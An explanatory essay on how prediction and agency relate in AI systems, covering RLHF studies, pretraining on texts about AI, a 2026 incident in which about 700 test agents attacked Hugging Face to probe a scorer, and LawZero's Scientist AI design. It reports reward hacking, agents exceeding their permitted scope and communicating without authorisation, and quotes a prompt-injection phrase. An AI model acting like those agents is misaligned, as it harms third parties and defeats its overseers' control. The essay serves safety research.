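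A scaffold then connects the model to files, a web browser or other programs. This greatly increases the network's power to affect the world, since software now carries out what it writes, but the scaffold itself doesn't change the network or add a reward. A base model in a scaffold could pursue a goal by playing a character who has one. A network trained with reinforcement learning on tasks has also practiced choosing steps that lead to a reward.

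### Worse at predicting, more predictable

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured how further training affects a model's ability to predict text. They tested the base models Llama 2 and OLMo, and versions of each that had gone through RLHF, on nine collections of text, including web pages, news stories, scientific papers and conversations with assistants. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

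The RLHF versions predicted worse on all nine collections, even on conversations of the kind they had been trained to produce. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The RLHF versions still did worse, so the decline was not just a superficial change that a little more training could reverse.

The RLHF models predicted their own writing much better than the base models did. On its own text, an RLHF model gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7. When the researchers generated 100 replies to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token phrases appeared in an average of 60% of an RLHF model's replies. One model used the same long passages in the same order in almost all its answers to a question about two programming languages, with varied text in between.

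Li and colleagues suggest that these passages work as an outline. To write a long, coherent reply or carry out any plan, an agent must be able to count on what it will do later, but a predictor of other people's text has to remain uncertain wherever those people might do different things. On this view, a model that acts inevitably loses some predictive skill, and they propose that general systems might combine a separate predictor with an agent.

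The loss is clearer from the measurements than its cause. Raters may have liked a certain style, in which case the repeated passages would reflect their taste and have little to do with planning. The comparison also treats everything after pretraining as one step, so it cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of reinforcement learning. But anyone who wants trustworthy probabilities has reason to be wary of those from a model that a company has trained to please its users.

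Perplexity on documents also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the results of actions, which agents need to do. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tests this at 710 decision points in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. At each point, it compares the log probability a model gives to the observation that actually followed an action with the log probability it gives to a mismatched observation. A model could get worse at predicting the next word of a news story and still do well on this test.

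### Training on stories about AI

Descriptions of AI in pretraining text could also influence a later agent. A model playing an AI assistant can draw on novels about murderous computers, news reports, and research papers about machines that deceive their makers. If these lead it to predict that an AI would misbehave, it may misbehave in that role.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI and about evil machines in fiction, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. For the other two, they added documents written by language models, about 1% of the text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in the documents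 added for one model and well in those added for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each offering one action that followed its developers' intentions and one that did not. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the new system the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503.

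| Pretraining text | Bad choices on questions the documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose badly half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The documents about misbehaving AI also made no difference on the questions they did not cover. So the evidence that bad examples make a model worse is fairly weak. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new questions. They also worked better than removing text about AI, perhaps because a model trained on very few examples of such choices can't identify what is wrong with the bad option.

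The benefit lasted through instruction tuning and further training on pairs of better and worse replies. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples 9%. The model trained with bad examples ended up choosing better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

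These results do not show that pretraining gave any model a goal. The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and each requires only one choice. Under Soares's definition, a system wants an outcome only if it keeps pursuing it despite obstacles, and these models were too small to use tools or complete long tasks. The experiment does show that text alone can affect the character that later training starts from, without any reward for effects. Tice and colleagues did not test whether this influence survives reinforcement learning on task success, which they say is now common at the leading companies.

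The text that models train on is also less independent of earlier models than it used to be. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on these, which reinforces the computation that produced the explanation. Over several generations, training would favour computations that had made the world's text more like their own output.

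This is a version of retraining on influenced data. As with the video site, influence can build up even though no single round of training rewards it. A developer could weaken the loop by removing text written by earlier models, but it is harder to remove text in which people put what they learned from those models in their own words.

### The source of the agency in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on hacking tasks, some of them impossible. About 700 agents that should have been working separately joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked.

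The scaffold and the test can explain part of this, since they supplied the tools, the aim of passing and a lot of time to think. OpenAI says the main participants were agents using very large amounts of reasoning. But the instructions also told the agents to use only the intended method, and some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and then went ahead. A goal that came entirely from the instructions would have included those limits.

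Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of the rest. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training reinforced them. It says this "may have contributed" to the attack. It also believes that the unauthorised communication developed from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Imitation may also have had an effect, for example when agents described themselves as a "swarm", but neither investigation tested for it.

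METR's report cannot settle the question. Its scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the main model, and the investigators could not run that model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which record the reasons the agents gave for joining the attack but not which stage of training made those reasons persuasive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused such behaviour. Investigators could test this by giving the same impossible tasks, tools and time to copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training, and seeing which copies stop when they run out of permitted methods.

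## Scientist AI: the design of a predictor without goals

Scientist AI is a plan for a predictor that, unlike language models, is neither trained to imitate people nor rewarded for pleasing them and finishing tasks. Yoshua Bengio and a team called Safe Artificial Intelligence For Humanity proposed it in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with Bengio as co-president and scientific director, is now developing it. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a fuller design, which Bengio and colleagues set out with formal definitions and proofs.

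The 2025 version had two parts. A world model would propose causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains the split using the game of Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can train on as many simulated games as its developers have the computing power to run. Similarly, a compact theory of the world could generate practice questions for the inference machine, so more computing power would improve the answers even without new data. The design depends on the world model finding good theories, which nobody can guarantee. One remedy in the plan was to give the model every theory that human scientists have already proposed.

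The 2026 version centres on a single network, the Predictor. This version specifies what each part of the system must do, but some parts, including the one that prepares the training data, don't yet have an algorithm.

### One claim in the pipeline

Suppose a mining company writes on its website, "The river below the mine is safe to drink." A language model would train on that sentence as it stands. Scientist AI would first rewrite it as a record that the company made this claim on its website on a certain date. The record is true even if the water is unsafe. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation and the resulting record a communication act.

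The same step handles sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said hello. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven results enter the data as facts. A sensor reading from the river would enter as a fact, but the company's press release about its sensors would enter only as a record of what the company said.

The claim that the river is safe becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed. The Predictor estimates its posterior probability. Suppose the probability starts at 50%, and companies like this one say the river is safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. The company's statement is then weak evidence and raises the probability only to 54%. Next, a fishing club writes that the river is unsafe. If clubs do this 10% of the time when a river is safe and 60% of the time when it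 isn't, the odds of safety fall to a sixth of what they were, and the probability drops to 16.5%.

A model trained to continue text answers a different question. On the same figures, the probability that the company's next statement will call the river safe is

0.165 × 0.95 + 0.835 × 0.80 ≈ 0.82

Both answers can be perfectly calibrated, but 0.82 describes the company and 0.165 describes the river.

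A second network, the Explainer, helps with harder questions by proposing other statements that might matter, such as "The dam at the mine leaked in February." The Predictor then assigns probabilities to those statements. Suppose its quick answer was a 0.30 probability that the river is safe. It gives the leak a probability of 0.7, and the river a 0.03 chance of being safe if the dam leaked and 0.48 if it didn't. Averaging over the two cases gives 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.165, which is lower than the quick answer. Training penalises such inconsistencies, and the user can see that the leak was the reason for the lower figure. Ten statements can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, so the system would sample some of them instead of checking them all.

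Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations. Otherwise the Predictor could explain a mining company's statement about a river's safety entirely by what mining companies tend to say, and never learn to estimate whether the river is safe.

### Imitation and approval

Bengio and colleagues expect this design to remove two sources of unintended goals. One is the imitation of human drives. A computer in a novel might tell the crew that it won't let them switch it off, and a language model learns to produce such lines in similar contexts. The Predictor would instead learn that a novelist wrote this line for a fictional computer. It would have to explain why the novelist wrote it, and its training would not reward it for talking like the computer.

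The other source is the wish to please. Nobody rates the Predictor's answers, so its estimate for the river gets the same score whether or not the mining company likes it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the result as not a sycophant, a schemer or a saint. The Predictor could estimate whether an action would break a moral principle without being committed to that principle.

Contextualisation might also make the system harder to hijack. Attackers sometimes hide text such as "ignore all previous instructions" in a document that a language model will read. The Predictor would receive this only as a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero thinks familiar tricks like this will probably stop working but says the question needs more study.

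The design removes the Predictor's incentive to imitate people but leaves it able to do so. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate Predictor could do a language model's job if a program queried it, for each possible next word, for the probability that the text continues with any passage starting with that word. They offer this as evidence that the design sacrifices no predictive ability. But the same method would let a short scaffold turn the Predictor into a text generator that reproduces the characters and drives found in human writing. The safety of the design therefore depends partly on which questions people ask it.

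The design also rules out starting from a pretrained language model, because such a model has learned from text without these labels. Developers would therefore have to give up the most capable networks they have. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed fine-tuning an existing model in the short term and training from scratch only later. Experiments on fine-tuned models could show whether the new data and objective improve honesty, but such models might keep habits that the full design is meant to exclude.

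### Whether truth is the best explanation of text

The design assumes above all that facts about the world will dominate the best explanations of what people write. There is a good statistical reason to expect this. Suppose ten residents complain about the river. Each would complain with probability 0.6 if it were unsafe and 0.1 if it were safe, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. A theory that includes the state of the river gives all ten complaints a probability of

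0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.003

A theory that treats the complaints as unrelated events, each with the average probability of 0.35, gives all ten together a probability of 0.35¹⁰ ≈ 0.00003. The theory with the shared fact gives them a probability about 110 times higher, which would make up for nearly seven extra bits of length.

However, the theory that the residents are all repeating a rumour could fit the ten complaints equally well. Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually cause beliefs, and that a single fact explains evidence from many unrelated sources. Arsenic in the river would account for the complaints, the sensor readings, the dead fish and a visiting chemist's report in another language, whereas a rumour would account only for the complaints. Facts also constrain each other, because the river cannot be both safe and unsafe, even though it can be true that one person said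 it was safe and another said it wasn't.

This reply is convincing for questions about rivers, where people can take measurements. It is weaker for a question such as why a minister resigned, where almost all the evidence is what people say. A false story that everyone believes might explain the text as well as the truth does. An ideal Bayesian would then stay uncertain, but a trained network might settle on the popular story, and no measurement would correct it.

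A related assumption is that the Predictor will understand a statement in the intended way. During training, nobody tells it whether the river is safe, so it has to learn what "safe to drink" means from how the phrase relates to measurements, illnesses and other claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats these assumptions as testable. Researchers could check whether the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations, whether its answers contradict each other, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" on subjects where it has seen only claims. The paper reports no such tests.

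The Predictor also depends on the program that sorts its data. If a language model labelled a confident article as a direct measurement, the Predictor would treat the article's claims as certain. The design addresses this by labelling everything doubtful as a communication act, which is safer but leaves the Predictor fewer plain facts to learn from.

### Keeping consequences out of training

An accurate predictor could still learn to steer events if its training rewarded steering. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup result. He can predict a defeat and then play badly to make it come true. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent training from rewarding this strategy.

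The rule covers the training objective, the method of adjusting the network and the choice between saved versions. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and the effects of releasing its answers cannot change its score during that training run. The rule forbids rewards for predicted effects as well as observed ones. Otherwise, developers could ask the Predictor which of two versions of itself would do more good and keep that one. That would select for consequences even if neither version had been released.

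The Predictor still has to learn to forecast consequences. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training objective in two. One part would fit the Predictor's beliefs about causes only to the records. The other would make its forecasts follow from those beliefs. Errors in the forecasts could not change the beliefs. If the Predictor forecast that publishing its estimate for the river would close the mine, training could correct that forecast, but it could not change the estimate to save or close the mine.

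LawZero says that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in any way. This definition is too broad, because an honest answer to "What will happen if you publish this estimate?" depends on the consequences of publishing the estimate, so even the Predictor would count as caring. The rule forbids training that favours an answer because of what the answer would cause.

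### Shuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically, in terms of shuffling all the ways the world could go after the system's release. A permitted shuffle leaves the past unchanged and replaces an event only with one that has the same prior probability. A simple example is swapping heads and tails for tomorrow's toss of a fair coin.

A predictor is consequence-invariant if no permitted shuffle changes its answers. If swapping heads and tails is permitted, for example, the predictor can give heads a probability of 0.5 but not 0.6. The swap would turn the question about heads into one about tails, and its answer would change from 0.6 to 0.4.

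The exact posterior always passes this test, because it depends only on the prior and the data, which a shuffle does not change. A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question also passes, so the test does not measure accuracy. A half-trained network will almost certainly fail, because some of its errors will favour one side by chance.

The paper therefore applies the requirement to the training process. If training has a certain chance of turning network A into network B, it must have the same chance of turning the mirror image of A into the mirror image of B. A reward for making the coin land heads would break this requirement, because it would push both A and its mirror image towards heads.

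### A walk that forecasts can push

The main example is a walker on a line of whole numbers who moves one place right or left at each step. Before each step, the system announces the probability of a move to the right. The walker then moves right with that probability, but the actual probability is kept between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast within those limits is therefore accurate. A system could steer the walker right by announcing 0.75 or left by announcing 0.25, and nobody could detect this by comparing its forecasts with the results.

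Suppose the walker is at 0 when the system is released. One permitted shuffle swaps left and right in every future step and replaces each announced probability *q* with 1 − *q*. Let *Q*(right | *z*) be the Predictor's forecast when the walker is at position *z*. If the shuffle cannot change the Predictor's answers, then

*Q*(right | *z*) = *Q*(left | −*z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*)

Now let *b*(*z*) = *Q*(right | *z*) − ½, which is the push to the right at position *z*. Subtracting ½ from both sides of the equation gives

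*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

Mathematicians call such a function odd. If the Predictor outputs 0.75 at position 1, it must output 0.25 at position −1 and 0.5 at position 0.

The Predictor can't drive the walker to position 3 from every side, because it would have to push right at both 1 and −1, which the equation rules out. The table shows the push that each of three strategies would need at different positions.

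| Position | Towards 3 from every side | Towards 3 or −3, whichever is nearer | Towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| −1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Does the rule allow it? | No | Yes | Yes |

A predictor using the strategy in the middle column would still be steering, but it could not control which of the two targets the walker reached first. A walker starting from 0 is equally likely to reach either first.

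The last column shows a limit that Bengio and colleagues point out themselves. The rule does not exclude a pull towards 0, because such a pull is symmetric, and it can be strong. If the walker moves towards 0 three quarters of the time, and is equally likely to go either way when it is at 0, then in the long run it spends about 78% of its time within one step of 0. Without the pull, it would wander further and further away. The mirror is centred on the walker's position at release, because a shuffle cannot change the past. In this example, the rule would therefore not exclude a predictor that used its influence to keep things as they were.

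In a variation on the example that gives more protection, the positions form a ring, and a random spin moves the walker after the system is released. The permitted shuffles now include every rotation of the ring, so the Predictor has to give the same forecast at every position. It can still push the walker clockwise for ever, but it cannot make the walker settle at any particular position.

### How much the symmetry protects

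The protection also depends on the prior. The mirror argument works because the prior assigns equal probability to the announcements *q* and 1 − *q*. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the system releasing the forecasts that drive the walker to 3, those forecasts would be the correct posterior and would pass the test. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition that the exact posterior satisfies will depend on the prior in this way. It is therefore important that the people who choose the prior have no stake in the outcome.

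The rule also constrains the Predictor only when people can ask it both a question and that question's shuffled counterpart. The paper calls this a critical caveat and leaves it for later work. It could matter a great deal, because few important events have a simple counterpart. For example, no permitted shuffle simply swaps a bank run with a calm month, because the two differ in probability and in almost everything that follows. Other shuffles always exist, such as ones that rearrange the chance events that determine which depositor hears a piece of news first, but the statements they produce would usually be too complicated for anyone to ask about.

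For this reason, the informal rule probably matters more in practice than the formal one. An auditor with access to the training code could check that no reward, update or choice of model version uses the effects of the Predictor's answers. The paper concedes that the formal property is difficult to test by observing a system's behaviour. It also leaves open exactly how the two rules relate, but argues that a training objective that rewarded certain futures would break both.

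### Choosing between accurate forecasts

Neither version of the rule determines which forecast to publish when several would be accurate. In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses. Bengio and colleagues treat each release as an intervention, do(release *q*), and require the Predictor to learn its effects. The intervention can change the Predictor's beliefs only about the future. If the system announces a high risk of a bank run, for example, the Predictor should predict that more depositors will panic, but it should not infer that the bank was already in trouble.

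The scaffold looks for a value *q* that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(event | do(release *q*))

This is the condition for a fixed point. For the bank whose depositors react to a newspaper forecast, the Predictor would output both 0.30 and 0.98 as fixed points. The scaffold then selects one under written rules that people can inspect. If the rule is to select the forecast with less predicted harm, the scaffold would print 0.30.

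The Predictor never has to choose, but the system as a whole now has a preference about bank runs, which people wrote into ordinary code. This is an improvement over a preference hidden in a neural network, because a regulator could read the rule and object to it. But somebody has to write rules that work for every subject that the system's forecasts influence.

When no fixed point exists, one proposal is for the scaffold to release the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the equation. This could harm a patient in Hudson's intensive care unit, where a forecast above 70% triggers the extra care that a high-risk patient needs. The scaffold would release the closest forecast, 70%, and the patient would miss that care. Separate forecasts for do(extra care) and do(ordinary care) would serve the doctors better.

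Finding the fixed points could also take a lot of computation. Checking every whole percentage for one forecast takes 101 questions. If two forecasts affect each other, such as those for a country's inflation and its currency, there are 10,201 pairs to check.

### Predicting a world without the predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggested a different way to deal with self-fulfilling forecasts, in which the system could make its predictions as if it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world. The Predictor would then have no reason to consider the possible effects of its answers, much like Armstrong's counterfactual oracle.

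One reader objected online that such a system can predict only a world in which it doesn't exist. People want its forecasts so that they can act on them, and their actions will make the real world differ from the predicted one. The predicted world would also leave out the system's electricity use, its chips and its staff's work, which could affect the economy and even the weather. The electricity and chips probably make little difference to most forecasts, but people's reactions can change the outcome a lot, as with the counterfactual oracle.

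The 2026 design largely resolves this objection. The Predictor can still predict what would happen if the system released no forecast, but it can also do so for a released forecast of 0.30 or 0.98. Users can therefore get forecasts that account for the effects of their own release.

The drawback is that the Predictor must learn a good deal about its own influence. The 2025 plan described a system with no built-in situational awareness. In the later design, training includes questions about the effects of the system's releases, and Bengio and colleagues suggest adding data from small artificial situations in which predictions change outcomes. Cohen and Hutter had argued that a planner inside a predictor would have no reason to believe that its choices affected the outside world. The new training questions would supply much of the knowledge they expected such a planner to lack. Bengio and colleagues,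 who include Cohen, rely instead on the claim that training gives the Predictor no reason to use this knowledge to pursue a goal.

The Predictor's own influence may also be hard to forecast. The design requires that future events follow the same causal laws as past ones, so the Predictor can learn from how people reacted to earlier forecasts by economists or doctors. Those reactions may be a poor guide to how people will respond to a machine they trust more than any economist. The Predictor would then have the least evidence about the effects of its first widely read forecasts.

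The same critic worried that the system could leave notes for itself by changing the world in ways that show up in its later training data, perhaps without representing that it was doing so. Bengio and colleagues forbid such feedback within a training run but allow a later run to include what happened after earlier releases, as ordinary records. This does not reward the earlier Predictor, but influence can build up over repeated retraining even if no run rewards it, as it did on Hardt's video site.

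Contextualisation could help here if LawZero kept a complete log of what each version released. A later Predictor could then learn that a forecast of 0.98 came before the bank run and might have caused it. Without the log, its data would show only that the bank failed, and it might infer that similar banks are fragile.

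## Scientist AI: the safety bound and the objections to it

A Predictor without goals could still do harm, because a correct answer can help someone make a poison. Training might also produce a Predictor whose errors hide a danger from the people who rely on it. Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that withholds answers likely to cause harm, and prove a bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even with the guardrail.

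### What the guardrail compares

The designers first name a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. Before the scaffold releases an answer *q*, it asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases *q* and how likely H is if it doesn't. It compares the two probabilities as log-odds, where

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and calculates

Δ = logit *Q*(H | do(release *q*)) − logit *Q*(H | do(withhold *q*))

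If Δ is at least a threshold *α*, the scaffold outputs a symbol that means "no prediction" instead of *q*.

Suppose H is a poisoning in a certain city this year. The Predictor gives it a probability of 0.3% if the scaffold releases the answer and 0.1% if it doesn't. The log-odds are −5.81 and −6.91, so Δ is about 1.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold withholds the answer.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns the steps a 55% chance of working. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm the designers have named, so the scaffold gives no answer.

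Because the rule compares odds, the increase in the probability of harm it allows depends on how likely the harm already is. A threshold of 0.5 lets an answer multiply the odds by almost *e*^0.5 ≈ 1.65. The scaffold would block an answer that raised the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million, but release one that raised it from 30% to 41%. It would also release the figure in the toxin example if the chance of harm were already 29% without it. Designers who care about the number of victims would also need to limit the absolute increase in probability.

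The comparison also assumes that silence is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that designers would need a separate analysis when silence carries its own risk, as it might for a doctor waiting for a forecast.

The same Predictor produces the answer and estimates the harm, so an error in the network can disable the check. A network that ignored the effects of releasing answers, but was accurate about everything else, would give H the same probability whether or not an answer was released. Δ would then be zero, and the scaffold would never withhold anything. Training includes questions about the effects of releases, and a few tests would probably expose such a crude failure. A Predictor that was wrong about only the most harmful releases would be much harder to detect.

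### The theorem

In the paper's terms, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. This limit applies to everything the system releases, while *α* applies to one answer at a time. The probabilities in this definition come from the exact posterior, so a hazard that the data give no reason to expect does not count.

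Theorem 5.26 of the paper states that at every step *t* of training,

P(the Predictor at step *t* is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors refer to loss bands, which are groups of networks with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the networks have random settings, before any training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band at any step. If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous within each band, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

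The proof takes only a few lines. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely the network is to be in each one:

P(dangerous) = the sum over all bands of P(band) × P(dangerous | band)

By assumption, training raises the dangerous share of a band to at most C_bad times its initial share, and the initial share is at most R_shell. Each P(dangerous | band) is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is their average.

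The theorem depends almost entirely on its assumption, called the no-large-enrichment condition. Formally, the condition requires only that C_bad be finite, but the theorem is useful only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. If C_bad were a billion in the example above, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows from the condition by simple algebra, and that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice.

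They offer a simpler result to readers who reject the condition. If the Predictor converges to the exact posterior, and the exact posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, then the system is safe in the limit. But real training stops before the limit, so a developer needs something like the theorem, which covers every step.

### Why dangerous errors might be rare

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares harmful steering to winning at Go. If about one move in a hundred is good at each turn and a player makes about 100 moves, the chance of playing a good move every time at random is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A Predictor that steered people towards a disaster would similarly have to make many errors that all served the same plan.

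Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users through 100 risky replies each, the Predictor would have to wrongly rate 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of networks made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of networks that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

A neural network's errors are not independent, however. If a network learned the false rule that reassuring replies never hurt anyone, it could make all 10,000 errors at once. If one network in a thousand learned that rule, the dangerous share could be about one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, they need some other reason to think R_shell is small.

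Their more careful argument is geometric. It treats each network in a loss band as a direction away from the exact posterior, in a space with *d* dimensions, roughly one for each question that people could ask. Suppose only *m* of these dimensions matter for H, and let *v* be the share of a network's squared error that lies in them. If every direction is equally likely, the average share is *b* = *m*/*d*. The paper's Lemma B.5 limits the chance that a network's share reaches some higher value *v*:

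P(share ≥ *v*) ≤ exp(−*dD*/2)

*D* = *v* ln(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))

With invented values of *d* = 10,000 and *m* = 20, the average share is 0.002. If a network is dangerous only when its share is at least 0.05 (25 times the average), then *D* ≈ 0.114 and the bound is about *e*⁻⁵⁷¹, or 10⁻²⁴⁸.

The full version of the bound adds three corrections to the exponent. The first allows for several patterns of error that would each cause the harm. If any set of 20 of the 10,000 dimensions could cause it, there would be about *e*¹⁴² such sets, and the bound would weaken to *e*⁻⁴²⁹. The second allows for initial networks that are not spread evenly over the band, and the third for features of training that happen to single out dangerous networks. If the corrections add up to more than 571, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

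The argument can also fail if harmful errors lie in what the paper calls flat directions, where errors hardly affect the loss. Suppose the loss gives errors in the 20 harmful dimensions a hundredth of the weight it gives other errors. Networks with the same loss can then have errors ten times as large in those dimensions, and the average share rises from 0.002 to about 0.17. A typical network in the band would be well above the danger threshold of 0.05.

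Bengio and colleagues recognise this weakness and require training to give non-negligible weight to questions about harm. This helps, but a few crucial questions could still get almost no weight even if the total were adequate. If 5% of the training questions concerned harm but only one in a million concerned a new kind of weapon, errors about that weapon would barely change the loss.

### From random networks to trained ones

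The paper compares a trained network only with random networks that have the same loss, to answer the objection that training produces networks very unlike random ones. Random networks that predict as well as a trained one are extremely rare. If a network answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, the chance that it got them all right would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. Nobody could generate random networks until one landed in a low-loss band and then check whether it was dangerous. For the bands that matter most, the claim that R_shell is small therefore depends on the geometric argument.

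The comparison with Go also shows that rarity alone proves little, because training finds networks that play Go well even though they are extremely rare among random networks. Even a network trained only to predict human moves, with no reward for winning, plays far better than a random one. Bengio could reply that this network's training data contained good Go moves, whereas harmful errors take a Predictor away from what its data support. This difference matters because it means training pushes against harmful errors, but a weak push might not remove them before training stops.

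Training a network to predict well could make it more likely to be dangerous by favoring a general ability to plan. Suppose that planning helps a network predict and that every dangerous network needs it. Suppose also that one random network in 10²⁴⁰ can plan and one planner in 10⁸ is dangerous, so the dangerous share of random networks is 10⁻²⁴⁸. If training makes planning almost universal, the chance of a dangerous Predictor rises by a factor of about 10²⁴⁰, to one in 100 million. If one planner in a hundred were dangerous, the chance would be 1%, even though the initial dangerous share would still be only 10⁻²⁴². The rarity of planners cancels out, so the chance depends on the share of capable planners that are dangerous, which cannot be derived from the geometry.

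Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training provides no signal towards dangerous networks, so it could concentrate on them only through accidental correlations. They expect the correction to the exponent to grow with the number of harmful dimensions rather than the size of the whole space. With 20 harmful dimensions, training might then multiply the dangerous share by something like *e*²⁰, or about 500 million, which is negligible compared with 10²⁴⁸.

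This expectation is an assumption. Consequence-invariance removes any reward for causing harm, but it would not break a correlation between planning and harm if planning improved predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for such correlations by taking networks with the same loss and testing whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, can be used to identify the dangerous ones. If they could, C_bad would probably be large.

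### Whether the exact posterior is safe

The theorem compares every Predictor with the exact posterior but doesn't prove that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues list as a separate assumption. That assumption could fail because the guardrail checks answers one at a time, and small increases in the log-odds of H can add up. Suppose each of 20 answers raises the log-odds by 0.4. Each one passes a threshold of 0.5, but if the increases add up, they raise the log-odds by 8, which takes the probability of H from 0.1% to about 75%.

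The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers and leaves the details to later work. With a budget of 0.5 and 20 answers, each answer could raise the log-odds by up to 0.025. A service that gave millions of answers would have to make each one's allowance so small that the errors in its harm estimates would probably exceed it.

The posterior could also be wrong about harm, either because the data are insufficient or because one of its hypotheses contains a strategic actor. Bengio and colleagues reply that if the posterior assigns substantial probability to a malicious agent, it will also assign a higher probability to harm, which makes the guardrail more cautious. This is a good reply if the agent is part of the world the data describe, such as a hostile AI hiding on some company's servers.

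The safety theorem is a weaker reply to Christiano's argument about Solomonoff induction, in which beings inside a hypothesis write its predictions. If they predicted a low probability of harm, the posterior would include that prediction. Because the paper uses the same posterior to define danger, a Predictor that repeated their estimate would count as safe even if the estimate was false. Bengio and colleagues expect a broad, neutral prior to give little weight to mechanisms that could support a harmful plan, but the theorem does not establish this.

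### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network might contain the information that an action is dangerous and still answer that it is safe. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), after a 2021 report by Christiano and two colleagues. In the example of the camera that shows a diamond in a vault, a network could learn to answer whether the diamond is there or whether a person looking at the picture would think it is. The two answers differ only when something has fooled the person, and people are then likely to mark the wrong answer as correct.

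Scientist AI separates claims from facts partly to keep these questions apart. Training also penalises inconsistencies between an answer and the Explainer's reasons, so a network that hid an action's danger would have to make many related answers consistent with the false one. This makes hiding harder, at least for knowledge the network can put into words.

Bengio says that this does not solve ELK but is enough for safety. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers, though it might still answer "unknown" about something it knows. Future harm is uncertain, so a user would ask about a statement of probability instead, such as "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%". That statement is either true or false, and the system doesn't act unless the Predictor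 is confident that it is true.

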